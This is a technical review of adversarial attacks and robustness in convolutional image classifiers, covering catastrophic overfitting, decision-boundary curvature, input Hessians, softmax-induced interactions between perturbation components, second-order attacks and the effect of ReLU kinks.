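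The gap was also much larger when the signs of the changes came from the gradient than when they were random. To second order, the gap consists of terms for single values and terms for pairs. The terms for single values depend on the squared change, which is the same whether a value moves up or down. The excess for gradient signs must therefore come from pairs, so the components interact in the loss. They may not interact inside the network, however, because a gradient-sign perturbation moves the margin much further than random noise does, and the curve that turns margins into losses could account for much of the excess.

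All these networks are convolutional. Srinivas and colleagues exclude self-attention, the main operation in vision transformers, from their method, so the figures may not apply to those models.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training is expensive because a multi-step attack has to be run for every training image. Training on the fast gradient sign method is much cheaper, but it can fail suddenly, and the failure is a breakdown of linearity. Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 8/255. At first, training worked. The average loss under a multi-step attack was never more than 1.05 times the loss under the one-step attack, so a single step was nearly as good as many. Then, around epoch 23, three things happened within a single pass through the training data:

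- accuracy under the multi-step attack fell from 40.1% to zero
- accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%
- gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

This is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network has learned to resist the one attack it trains on by making the gradient at the clean image a poor predictor of the loss at the end of the step. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, as an early sign of the collapse, the one-step attack lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. *SORA* (2026) points out that this requires high curvature along the gradient, since the loss has to rise at first and then fall before the step ends.

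Shorter steps help, as expected if the cause is a failing linear approximation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that an earlier remedy, starting the one-step attack from a random point, works by making the perturbation shorter. The usual explanation had been that it made the training attacks more varied. With the recommended settings, the perturbation is typically as long as a plain step of 7/255. Training with that plain step gave an accuracy of 45.4% under multi-step attacks, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for a full 8/255 step. All three runs were stopped before any collapse. The random start only postpones the collapse, and at a cap of 10/255 its accuracy under these attacks was zero.

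One-step training can avoid the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented it by adding a penalty for poor gradient alignment, which worked even at caps of 24/255 and 32/255. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, dropped the alignment penalty and kept only the random noise it adds to the images. They report that the noise is enough to prevent the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) avoids the collapse at 8/255 by adapting the norm that limits the attack, using 1.02 times the compute of plain one-step training.

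Two-step training is a borderline case. Qin and colleagues' two-step network had zero accuracy under their strongest attack, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a different training schedule and step size to train a robust two-step network with the same cap on perturbation size.

The source of the nonlinearity is visible in a very small network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with one convolutional layer of four filters and observed the same collapse. One filter had become an edge detector that greatly amplifies fine noise, and setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Most of the filter's units are off on a clean image, but slight random noise switches nearly half of them on. Each unit adds up 27 colour values, so it may stay off when any one value changes but switch on when several change together. The single effects through that unit are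 then zero, and its entire contribution to the joint effect is an interaction. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not perturb single values, so it is unknown how often this happens, but it is at least a plausible source of strong interactions.

Training produces this strong nonlinearity. The ResNet-18 began with a gradient alignment of 0.85. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that alignment is at least 0.5 at any cap for wide one-layer convolutional networks with random weights. These results agree with the theorems on random networks, but the collapse shows that training can destroy near-linearity within one epoch.

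### Flat and curved directions of the decision boundary

Other studies measure the shape of the decision boundary, the set of points where two classes have equal logits. The softmax does not affect this set. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) found in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* that the boundary near ordinary images is flat in most directions and curved in a few, and that the classifier was most vulnerable in the curved directions.

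*Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) uses curvature to explain why one perturbation can fool a network on many images. If decision boundaries were flat, a shared perturbation would have to be much larger than the ones that work. The directions perpendicular to the boundary near many images also span more dimensions than there are classes, which would be impossible for a linear classifier.

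Paiton and colleagues measured curvature more thoroughly, using a method that they say corrects errors in earlier estimates. They worked with the difference between two logits in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, at boundary points near 50 test images. At every point, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It curved more strongly in the directions that attacks use than in random directions, which supports the 2017 finding. Adversarial training made boundaries flatter. Across their experiments, the training method affected curvature much more than the architecture did.

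Paiton and colleagues' search for short perturbations also tests linearity. For each of 100 images, they found a perturbation that changes the class, then more, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. If the logits were linear, ten classes would give nine flat boundaries around an image, and an exact search would find at most nine such directions. They found 50 for every image, and the later perturbations were not much longer. In the ordinarily trained network, a perturbation of length 0.25 along the tenth direction reduced accuracy to 10%. An inexact search could miss part of a direction and find the rest later, but reaching a boundary along that remainder would usually take a much longer perturbation. So the logits of ordinary networks are probably not linear throughout a ball of radius 0.25, although they may still be close to linear along the path of a particular attack.

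The curvature of the boundary does not directly measure interactions between components, because the interaction share depends on how the margin grows on the way to the boundary, not just on where it reaches zero. For example, if a perturbation has two components of sizes a and b, the margins a² + b² − 1 and √(a² + b²) − 1 have the same round boundary. The components interfere with each other in the second margin but do not interact in the first, which is a sum of separate functions of a and b. A flat boundary is not evidence of additivity either, since any increasing function of a linear score has flat boundaries, including functions in which every pair of components interacts.

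### Whether lower curvature makes a network robust

If attacks owed most of their strength to curvature, a less curved network should be much harder to fool. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) reports that it is. The method, called CURE, adds a penalty to the training loss, which *The Dark Side* (2022), a paper on security in chip design, writes as

R = ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

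where z is a direction along the gradient and h is a step size. The penalty is large when the gradient changes quickly along that direction. The 2018 paper reports robustness comparable to adversarial training and calls the result "somewhat surprising", since others had blamed the linearity of networks for their vulnerability.

Stronger attacks later weakened the claim. Qin and colleagues tested the published CIFAR-10 networks with perturbations of up to 8/255, and CURE kept 37.6% accuracy, compared with 44.5% for adversarial training. When they retrained both with a smooth activation, accuracy rose to 45.4% and 48.8%. CURE is still a large improvement over ordinary training, which leaves almost no accuracy under such attacks.

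The result does not contradict the linear explanation, because the penalty also discourages large gradients. Halving the loss everywhere would halve every gradient and divide R by four without making the network any more linear. Testing whether curvature or steepness matters requires networks that differ in only one of them. Srinivas and colleagues come close with low-curvature networks, which use activations whose curvature can be reduced during training and limit how much each layer can amplify its input. The table gives their CIFAR-100 results, with accuracies under L2 attacks by projected gradient descent.

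| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at L2 0.1 | Accuracy at L2 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Smooth activation and weight decay | 18.1 | 70 | 77.4% | 38.0% | 16.2% |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 70 | 77.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
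| Low-curvature network and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

Robustness is much more closely related to gradient length than to curvature. The three networks with gradient lengths around 20 keep 16% to 18% accuracy at the larger attack size, although their curvature ranges from 70 to 271. The four with gradient lengths of 8 to 10 keep 38% to 45%. CURE has more curvature than the plain low-curvature network but more than twice its accuracy at that attack size.

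Curvature has some effect when gradients are small. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty reduced curvature from 89 to 25 and raised accuracy against perturbations of L2 norm 0.2 from 38.1% to 42.7%, even though the gradients became slightly larger. Srinivas and colleagues argue that small gradients are not enough for robustness, because in a strongly curved network the gradient can grow quickly a short distance from the clean image.

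Lower curvature alone therefore does not remove vulnerability. Linear classifiers already suggested this, since they can be easy to fool even though their margin has no curvature. In a deep network, cutting curvature by a factor of four improved accuracy by only 1.6 points, which is hard to reconcile with the view that curvature provides most of an attack's strength. This evidence is not conclusive, because a curvature of 70 still allows considerable nonlinearity over a length of 0.2, and the reduction may have been in directions the attack does not use.

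Qin and colleagues penalised γ directly, usually together with the first-order term |δ·∇ℓ(x)|. On ImageNet with a cap of 4/255, this gave 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, although at 16/255 both were close to 6%. With two attack steps per training image on CIFAR-10, a penalty on γ alone gave 44.5%, whereas two-step adversarial training gave zero. It would be natural to credit linearity for this, but γ is taken on the loss, and a steep linear margin also produces a large γ. Qin and colleagues derive a bound that makes the connection explicit. For the cross-entropy loss,

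|δ·∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √(2(γ + r)/p),

where p is the probability of the true class and r is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. When r is small, reducing γ forces the first-order effect down too. The penalty thus acts on the additive part of the attack as well as on the nonlinear part.

### From linearity to additivity

If γ is small, no two components can interact strongly. Every subset of a perturbation obeys the same L-infinity cap, so the loss at each subset is within γ of its first-order prediction. The interaction of two components is calculated by adding and subtracting four such losses. The first-order predictions cancel, leaving only the four errors, so the interaction is at most 4γ in any context. The same reasoning applies to larger pieces, such as the top and bottom halves of a perturbation. The interaction between the halves is at most 3γ, because one of the four losses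 is that of the clean image, where the prediction is exact. If γ is 0.1, this limit is 0.3 units of loss.

The limit on the total interaction is much weaker. The joint effect minus the sum of n single effects contains one error for the joint effect and one for each single effect, so its limit is (n + 1)γ. With 256 regions and a γ of 0.1, this is 25.7, which is too large to be useful. For a smooth loss, the error of a single effect shrinks with the square of the change, which gives the tighter limit h‖δ‖² already used for random networks, where h is the largest norm of the Hessian in the range. Without a good estimate of h, measuring the single effects is simpler. This takes 258 evaluations of the network, one for each of the 256 regions, one for the clean image and one for the full perturbation.

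A large γ is harder to interpret. It could come from the softmax, from single values whose effects level off or accelerate, from a few strongly interacting pairs, or from many weakly interacting ones. The perturbation with the largest gap may also differ from the one an attack finds. Random subsets could help separate these causes. If an analyst switches on a random fraction p of the values, the average contribution of single-value nonlinearity to the gap is multiplied by p, and that of pair interactions by p². Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment on partial perturbations has nearly this design, but they measured the absolute size of the gap and did not separate the two contributions. Even separating them would give only the total over all pairs, so an analyst would still have to measure individual pairs to find out which components interact.

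## Pairwise interactions in the loss Hessian

Directly measuring the interaction between two colour values takes four evaluations of the network, and a CIFAR-10 image has 4.7 million such pairs. The input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, contains an estimate of every pair's interaction. For ReLU networks it also has a simple formula, which shows that these estimated interactions come from the softmax.

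### The second-order expansion

Let δᵢ be the change to colour value i, gᵢ the gradient of the loss at the clean image, and Hᵢⱼ the entries of the Hessian there. To second order, the joint effect is

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ_{i≠j} δᵢHᵢⱼδⱼ.

If value i changes alone, only gᵢδᵢ + ½Hᵢᵢδᵢ² remains. The diagonal terms of the Hessian are therefore part of the single effects, and describe how the effect of one value speeds up or levels off as that value changes. The first two sums add up all the single effects, so the last sum is the predicted total interaction. That sum counts each pair twice, once in each order, so the interaction of values i and j is δᵢHᵢⱼδⱼ.

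For a quadratic loss, the predicted interaction between components i and j is δᵢHᵢⱼδⱼ in every context, because the second difference of a quadratic function does not depend on which other components are present. The Shapley interaction index averages over contexts, so it also equals δᵢHᵢⱼδⱼ. If measured interactions change with the context, the loss must have higher derivatives or kinks that matter within the range of the perturbation.

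When the components are image regions, the interaction between two regions is the sum of δᵢHᵢⱼδⱼ over every value i in the first and every value j in the second.

### Interactions from the softmax

A ReLU network is exactly linear near almost every image, since a small enough change doesn't switch any unit on or off. Its logits there are z = Wx + b, with one row of W for each class. Their second derivatives are zero, and so is the Hessian of the logit margin, unless two classes tie for the highest logit among the wrong classes.

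The loss still has a Hessian. Cross-entropy is log Σₖ exp(zₖ) minus the logit of the true class. Its first derivative with respect to logit k is the probability pₖ, or pₖ − 1 for the true class. Differentiating again gives the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, which has pₖ(1 − pₖ) on the diagonal and −pⱼpₖ elsewhere. By the chain rule, the Hessian with respect to the image is

H = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W.

If a perturbation δ changes the logits by u = Wδ, then δᵀHδ equals Σₖ pₖuₖ² − (Σₖ pₖuₖ)², which is the variance of the logit changes weighted by the class probabilities. A variance cannot be negative, so H is positive semidefinite and the loss does not curve downwards in any direction. The variance is zero when all the logits change by the same amount, because such a change does not affect the softmax output. H therefore has rank at most K − 1 for K classes. For CIFAR-10, H is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix with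 rank at most nine.

Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, proved that for ReLU networks of convolutional and fully connected layers, H is positive semidefinite with rank at most K at almost every image. This doesn't make the loss convex, because the network's gradient jumps where a unit switches on or off, and the Hessian at a nearby image does not include the jump. They give the example of a sum of two step functions, which has a second derivative of zero almost everywhere but is not convex.

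Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, derive the Hessian for networks that may curve before the softmax. It has two terms:

H = Σₖ rₖ∇²zₖ + Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

J contains the first derivatives of the logits, and rₖ is the derivative of the loss with respect to logit k. The first term is the curvature of the network, which is zero in a ReLU network except at the kinks. The second term is the softmax Hessian again.

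With two classes, the softmax Hessian is p(1 − p)wwᵀ, where w is the gradient of the margin. The interaction between two components is therefore p(1 − p) times the product of their effects on the margin. If every component of an attack raises the margin, every pair has a positive interaction in the loss.

With more classes, the softmax can also make helpful components interfere. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.6 and two wrong classes have 0.2 each. One component adds 1 to the logit of the first wrong class, and another adds 1 to the logit of the second. Either one alone raises the loss by 0.295, but together they raise it by 0.523, so their interaction is −0.068. The Hessian predicts −0.04, minus the product of the two wrong classes' probabilities. (In the margin the interaction is −1, because only the highest wrong class counts and the second component adds nothing.)

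### One attack on several scales

A two-class linear model gives a clean image a margin of −4. A perturbation has 40 components, and each adds 0.2 to the margin, so the full perturbation raises it to +4. The individual effects on the margin sum to 8, which equals the joint effect, so the components do not interact in their effect on the margin.

The loss, log(1 + e^margin), rises from 0.018 on the clean image to 4.018 under the full perturbation, a joint effect of 4.0. One component alone raises the loss by only 0.0040, and 40 such effects sum to 0.159. The interaction share is therefore about 96%. The table gives two other measures of the same attack.

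| Utility | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0% |
| Loss | 0.159 | 4.0 | 96% |
| Probability of the wrong class | 0.156 | 0.964 | 84% |
| Loss, with all logits divided by ten | 0.323 | 0.4 | 19% |

Depending on the scale, the same attack thus appears to consist almost entirely of interaction or to have none. The loss is nearly flat when the model is confidently right, and its slope approaches 1 when the model is confidently wrong. When the components are added one at a time, the last raises the loss by 0.196, 49 times as much as the first. The model changes its answer at the 21st component on every scale in the table.

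The second-order expansion correctly predicts that interaction accounts for most of the attack's effect, but it underestimates the total. It predicts single effects that sum to 0.158, close to the true value, and an interaction of 0.551. The predicted joint effect is 0.71, while the true one is 4.0, an early sign that the expansion can fail at realistic perturbation sizes.

Dividing all the logits by ten reduces the share from 96% to 19% without changing any decision, and doubling them raises it to 99.9%. A share measured in the loss therefore depends heavily on the network's confidence, so two networks with identical decisions can have very different shares.

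The size of the Hessian has the same defect. Doubling the logits of the two-class model makes its Hessian at the clean image 13 times smaller, but the model is exactly as easy to fool. This may help explain a puzzling result of Yao and colleagues, who trained the same small CIFAR-10 network with different batch sizes. The network trained with batches of 512 images had an input Hessian whose largest eigenvalue averaged 100 on test images, compared with 235 for batches of 32. Its gradient was also less than half as long. Yet it was more vulnerable to a fast gradient sign attack of size 0.02, which left it with 12.9% accuracy, compared with 31.2% for the network trained with batches of 32.

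Gupta and Ajanthan strengthen gradient attacks by multiplying the logits by a factor before the softmax. One of their rules chooses the factor that makes the input Hessian largest. In a linear two-class model, that factor gives the true class a probability of about 92% on the clean image. They tested the rule on a ResNet-18 whose weights are all −1 or +1. Such networks had seemed robust because their loss gradients were too small for the attack to use. Under 20 steps of projected gradient descent on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 8/255, the binary network kept 27.0% accuracy without rescaling and none with it, while an ordinary ResNet-18 kept none even without rescaling. The rule also lowered the ordinary network's accuracy under a one-step attack from 7.6% to 5.4%.

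The attacks succeeded because the rescaling restored a usable gradient, and the larger Hessian was a side effect. The attacks still use only gradients, and the network and its decision boundaries were the same throughout. A second rule, which sets the factor from the first derivatives of the logits and a limit on confidence, also reduced the binary network's accuracy to zero.

### Many-step attacks

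Zhang and colleagues use the second-order expansion to compare one-step and many-step attacks. They consider plain gradient ascent, in which each step adds α times the current gradient to the perturbation. If the loss is quadratic, the gradient at x + δ is g + Hδ, so each step depends on the perturbation so far.

The calculation is easiest along the eigenvectors of H, a set of perpendicular directions in which the steps do not affect one another. Each direction has a curvature λ, its eigenvalue. Let q be the size of the clean image's gradient along one of them. A step from displacement d then adds α(q + λd), and after m steps the displacement is q((1 + αλ)^m − 1)/λ. If the steps become ever smaller and more numerous while their total size β = αm stays fixed, the displacement becomes

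d = q · (exp(βλ) − 1)/λ.

A single step of size β produces a displacement of βq in every direction. The many-step attack produces the same displacement in directions where λ is zero, a larger one where the loss curves upwards, and a smaller one where it curves downwards.

For example, let β = 1 and let the gradient have size 1 along two directions with Hessian eigenvalues 2 and 0.1. A single step moves the image by 1 in each direction. The many-step attack moves it by 3.19 in the first direction and 1.05 in the second. Ten steps of 0.1 come fairly close, moving it by 2.60 and 1.05.

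The many-step perturbation is also more than twice as long as the single step, so comparing them fairly requires shrinking it to the same length. Its components are then 1.34 and 0.44. Its first-order gain is 1.79, compared with 2.00 for the single step, but its second-order gain is 1.81, compared with 1.05. Its total gain is 3.60, compared with 3.05. The best possible perturbation of this length reaches 3.61, so following the gradient in small steps gives nearly all the benefit of the curvature without computing H.

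Zhang and colleagues prove that δᵀHδ, which they identify with the sum of interactions, is at least as large for the many-step attack as for the single-step attack. This holds for equal total step sizes and also for equal L2 lengths. In the example with equal lengths, δᵀHδ is 2.1 for the single-step attack and 3.6 for the many-step attack.

The proof leaves out the sign function and the clipping that L-infinity attacks use. The paper treats a tiny sign step as an approximate gradient step, but a sign step discards the relative sizes of the gradient components. If no component changes sign during a many-step L-infinity attack that reaches the perturbation limit, the attack ends at exactly the fast gradient sign perturbation, whatever the Hessian's eigenvalues are.

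When they extend the analysis to methods that make attacks transfer between networks, they also assume that the perturbation does not significantly change which units are active. For a ReLU network, this makes the logits linear and leaves only the softmax Hessian. Under these assumptions, components can interact in the loss but not in the margin, as long as the highest wrong class stays the same. The analysis therefore cannot explain the positive average interactions that Wang and colleagues measured in the margin.

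Interactions from the softmax may also be of very little use to an attacker. In the two-class linear model, the gradient lies along the only curved direction, so a many-step attack goes in the same direction as a single step. Recomputing the gradient therefore gains nothing, even though the interaction share in the loss can be 96%. With K classes, the gradient and the softmax curvature lie in the same space of at most K − 1 dimensions. Within that space, curvature can change only the mix of wrong classes that the attack promotes.

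### The diagonal in the sum of interactions

The quantity δᵀHδ includes the diagonal terms Hᵢᵢδᵢ², which belong to the effects of single components. Zhang and colleagues say in a footnote that they count these terms as the interaction of a component with itself. Since H is positive semidefinite for cross-entropy in their analysis, they conclude that the sum of interactions is never negative. This is correct if the sum includes the diagonal terms, but the sum over pairs of different components can be negative.

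This happens in the three-class example above, even though both components help the attacker. Each diagonal term is 0.16 and each off-diagonal term is −0.04, so the full sum is 0.24 and the sum over different components is −0.08.

The comparison of one-step and many-step attacks has the same gap. If each of the two directions in the numerical example is a single colour value, H is diagonal and no pair interacts. The full sum still rises from 2.1 to 3.6, because the many-step attack moves farther along a colour value whose own effect on the loss accelerates.

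Zhang and colleagues' formula for measuring the sum of interactions does exclude the diagonal. For each component, it subtracts what the component adds alone from what it adds when all the others are present. The diagonal term appears in both amounts and cancels, so the theorem and the measurements concern different sums.

The difference is often small. With n components of equal effect in the two-class model, the diagonal makes up only 1/n of δᵀHδ, or 2.5% in the 40-component example. The diagonal matters more when a few components dominate or when the components' effects on the logits oppose each other.

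### Attacks that use second derivatives

If curvature contributes much of an attack's strength, information about H might help an attacker find better perturbations. Yao and colleagues tested this by replacing the gradient g with H⁻¹g, the direction used in Newton's method. Their L-infinity version takes the sign of each entry and caps the perturbation at 0.1 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10. Their L2 version caps it at 2.8 on MNIST and 1.2 on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of their ordinarily trained convolutional networks.

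| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.5% |
| Gradient, L-infinity | 60.4% | 15.3% |
| H⁻¹g, L-infinity | 82.0% | 29.6% |
| Gradient, L2 | 14.3% | 12.4% |
| H⁻¹g, L2 | 33.2% | 22.9% |

The gradient outperformed H⁻¹g in every comparison under the same norm, including on the adversarially trained networks. Ten steps of the fast gradient sign method reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy further, to 4.5%. Changes in the gradient along the path evidently helped on CIFAR-10, but H⁻¹g did not capture them.

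Yao and colleagues suggest that the low rank of H caused numerical problems, since a matrix of rank nine with 3,072 rows has no inverse. They also note that an attacker aims to reach the decision boundary rather than to maximise the loss.

A more basic problem is that H⁻¹g divides the gradient by λ in each eigendirection, so it favours the directions in which the loss curves least, while a many-step attack favours those in which it curves most. In the numerical example with eigenvalues of 2 and 0.1, H⁻¹g points almost entirely along the flatter direction. At the same length as the other perturbations, it raises the loss by only 1.59, about half as much as the plain gradient does.

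In a network that is linear near the image, H has no inverse, but the equation Hδ = g for this direction still has solutions. If the gradients of the nine logit differences are linearly independent, every solution raises all nine wrong classes by the same amount relative to the true class. The loss gradient instead weights each wrong class by its probability, giving the most weight to the most likely one. An attacker needs only one wrong class to overtake the true class, so raising all nine equally wastes much of the perturbation. This would explain the weaker attacks, although an approximate solver may not have reached an exact solution.

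Qian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning*, report better results with H⁻¹g. Their attack recomputes the direction at each iteration and projects the perturbation back into the allowed set. It multiplies H by a vector without constructing H, by comparing the gradients at two points a tiny step apart along that vector. A solver then combines g, Hg, H²g and so on into an approximation of H⁻¹g.

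They compared it with 20 steps of projected gradient descent and with AutoAttack, which combines three gradient-based attacks with one that uses no gradients. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 8/255. SOAR is a training method that penalises a second-order estimate of the worst-case loss.

| Training | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack | Second-order attack |
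|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.14% | 0.05% | 0.08% |
| Adversarial, with projected gradient descent | 42.86% | 40.59% | 38.19% |
| SOAR | 56.06% | 19.66% | 35.45% |
| Adversarial, with the second-order attack | 54.72% | 45.98% | 49.27% |

The second-order attack was the strongest of these on the network with standard adversarial training, by 2.4 percentage points. Its lead was larger on 100 classes from ImageNet, where a network trained the same way kept 40.3% accuracy under the second-order attack and 48.7% under AutoAttack. On the SOAR network, however, AutoAttack lowered accuracy far more, without using second derivatives. SOAR's apparent robustness to projected gradient descent was mostly an artefact of the attack.

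These comparisons do not show how much curvature itself helps. At the precision that Qian and colleagues recommend, the solver needs 65 to 117 dimensions on CIFAR-10, and each dimension requires another gradient. A single iteration takes at least three times as many gradients as the whole 20-step projected gradient descent attack. Some of the advantage over that attack could come from the extra computation, although AutoAttack also takes a lot of it.

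The number of dimensions the solver used is also evidence about the source of the curvature. If the only curvature came from the softmax Hessian, the equation could be solved within nine dimensions on CIFAR-10. The solver used between 22 and 243, depending on the required precision. The extra dimensions could come from curvature in the network itself or from numerical error in the differences between nearby gradients.

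The MNIST results of Yao and colleagues need more caution. The fast gradient sign method reduced an ordinary ResNet-18 to 0.07% accuracy with perturbations capped at 8/255, whereas their convolutional network kept 60% accuracy with a cap three times as large. The networks differ, but a gap this large needs an explanation before the figures can support a claim about curvature.

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, provide a cleaner comparison, because they add second derivatives to a gradient attack while keeping the rest of the design similar. To give ReLU logits a useful Hessian, they average the network's output over Gaussian noise around the image. For an output f and noise η with variance σ², the Hessian of this average is

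E[η∇f(x + η)ᵀ]/σ²,

where E denotes the average over the noise. The estimate needs only gradients at noisy copies of the image. It includes the effect of units that the noise switches on or off, which the ordinary Hessian misses.

Adding the smoothed Hessian to the smoothed gradient reduced the mean squared error in predicting a ResNet-18's logits on CIFAR-10 from 0.013 to 0.001, for random points within an L2 distance of 0.25. The logits are therefore curved over this range, but the improvement does not establish that colour values interact. For perturbations in random directions, the average second-order term depends only on the diagonal of the Hessian, so nonlinear effects of individual colour values could account for much of the improvement.

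Torop and colleagues' attack minimises the quadratic estimate of the predicted class's softmax probability within an L2 limit. They restrict the search to the leading eigenvectors so the problem is small enough to solve. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that keep their predicted class.

| Attack | L2 0.1 | L2 0.2 | L2 0.3 | L2 0.4 | L2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 69.0 | 51.5 | 41.0 | 34.0 | 21.5 |
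| Smoothed gradient | 65.0 | 42.0 | 27.5 | 17.0 | 0.0 |
| Smoothed gradient and Hessian | 62.5 | 38.5 | 26.5 | 15.0 | 4.5 |

Most of the improvement over the plain gradient comes from smoothing. At a length of 0.4, smoothing lowers the figure by 17 points and adding the Hessian lowers it by another two. On MNIST at a length of 0.75, the reductions are 7.2 and 0.8 points, and the second reduction is only three of the 400 test images.

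Even this small gain is not a clean measure of interactions inside the network, because the attack targets a softmax probability, and the softmax can create interactions itself. The model in the 40-component example is linear, yet the interaction share is 84% on the probability scale. The comparison also leaves out many-step attacks, which can use curvature by recomputing the gradient at each step.

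At the largest CIFAR-10 perturbation, using the Hessian made the attack worse. With it, 4.5% of the images kept their class, compared with none under the smoothed gradient alone. Torop and colleagues suggest that the network's behaviour is too complex over such a large area for the higher-order terms to help.

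## Where second-order analysis fails

A Hessian describes the curvature of the loss or the margin at one image, and it can be a poor guide to how either behaves once the full perturbation is added.

### Large perturbations

The table follows the second-order prediction in the 40-component linear example as the attacker switches on more components.

| Components on | Margin | True rise in loss | Predicted rise | Predicted as share of true |
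|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −3 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 88% |
| 10 | −2 | 0.109 | 0.071 | 66% |
| 20 | 0 | 0.675 | 0.213 | 32% |
| 40 | +4 | 4.000 | 0.709 | 18% |

The second-order prediction fails because the softmax gives the loss its greatest curvature at the decision boundary. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is 0.25 there, 14 times its value at the clean image. The Hessian at a confidently classified image therefore misses most of the curvature along the attack's path.

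Expanding around the attacked image instead doesn't help. The second derivative is the same there as at the clean image, but the slope is close to 1, so the expansion predicts that removing the perturbation would lower the loss by 7.3. The predicted joint effect is therefore 0.71 or 7.3, depending on which image the expansion is taken around.

Adding higher derivatives does not help either. Third derivatives raise the prediction from 0.71 to 2.2, fourth derivatives to 4.9, and fifth derivatives to 8.5. The Taylor series converges only if the margin changes by less than √(4² + π²), about 5.1, and this attack changes it by 8.

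The problem disappears in this model if the utility is the logit margin, which is exactly linear. In a deep network, the logits are themselves nonlinear. When Torop and colleagues fitted a quadratic to the logits of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the typical error for random points was 0.03 within an L2 distance of 0.25, and 0.35 within a distance of 1.0. Attacks under an L-infinity cap of 8/255 can go farther than 1.0, and usually in more strongly curved directions.

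### Kinks

ReLU networks pose a different problem, because the second derivatives of their logits are zero except at the kinks, where units switch on or off. Two small functions illustrate what second-order analysis can miss as a result. In each, both components increase from 0 to 1.

| Function | Either component alone | Both | Predicted for both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, d₁ + d₂ − 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
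| min(d₁ + d₂, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The first function is a ReLU unit that is off at the clean image and stays off unless both components are present. The second, 1 − max(0, 1 − d₁ − d₂), contains a unit that is on at the clean image and lowers the score. Either component alone brings the unit's output to zero, so adding the other has no further effect.

Both functions are linear near the starting point, so their Hessians are zero there. The off-diagonal entries of the Hessian are also zero for a function without interactions. A zero Hessian of the margin in a ReLU network is therefore no evidence that the components act independently.

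If a unit takes its input directly from the image and two components push that input in the same direction, their interaction in the unit's output is never negative. A negative weight between the unit and the score reverses the sign of this interaction in the score.

### How many units switch under attack

Kinks matter only if real perturbations reach them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* presents a method that finds every kink on the straight line between two images. The line from an image to its fast gradient sign version passed through many linear regions, areas where no unit switches. In one set of tests on ordinarily trained networks, it crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per unit of length as a line in a random direction, but for a quarter of the lines the ratio was 0.99 or lower. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer regions along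 such lines.

The linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues can hold across many regions if the gradient barely changes between them. In the same experiment, however, the gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the clean image by more than 250% on average. This is a serious objection to the explanation, although a few images with very small clean gradients could dominate an average of relative errors.

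The number of regions alone is a poor measure of how much the gradient changes. On the much longer lines from a black image to a CIFAR-10 test image, the three networks tested had on average between 2,583 and 14,065 regions. Yet between 92 and 223 evenly spaced gradients were enough to estimate the integral of the gradient to within 5%, excluding images that needed more than 1,000. Most kinks evidently changed the gradient very little or cancelled one another. Bartlett and colleagues proved that in random ReLU networks, too, the gradient can jump at a kink while the function as a whole stays close to linear.

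According to a lemma in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026), one switch adds or removes a single pattern of input weights, which is a rank-one change in the local linear map. This change can still be large, depending on the weights. Regions also differ in shape. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) gives examples of two images that look quite different but lie in the same region, so a region can be long in one direction even if a step in the gradient-sign direction leaves it quickly.

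*Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi et al., 2018) counted how many ReLU units switched during an attack on a four-layer MNIST network. On average, only a small percentage switched in each of 1,000 small steps. These switches can add up, so the average per step doesn't establish how many units switched over the whole attack.

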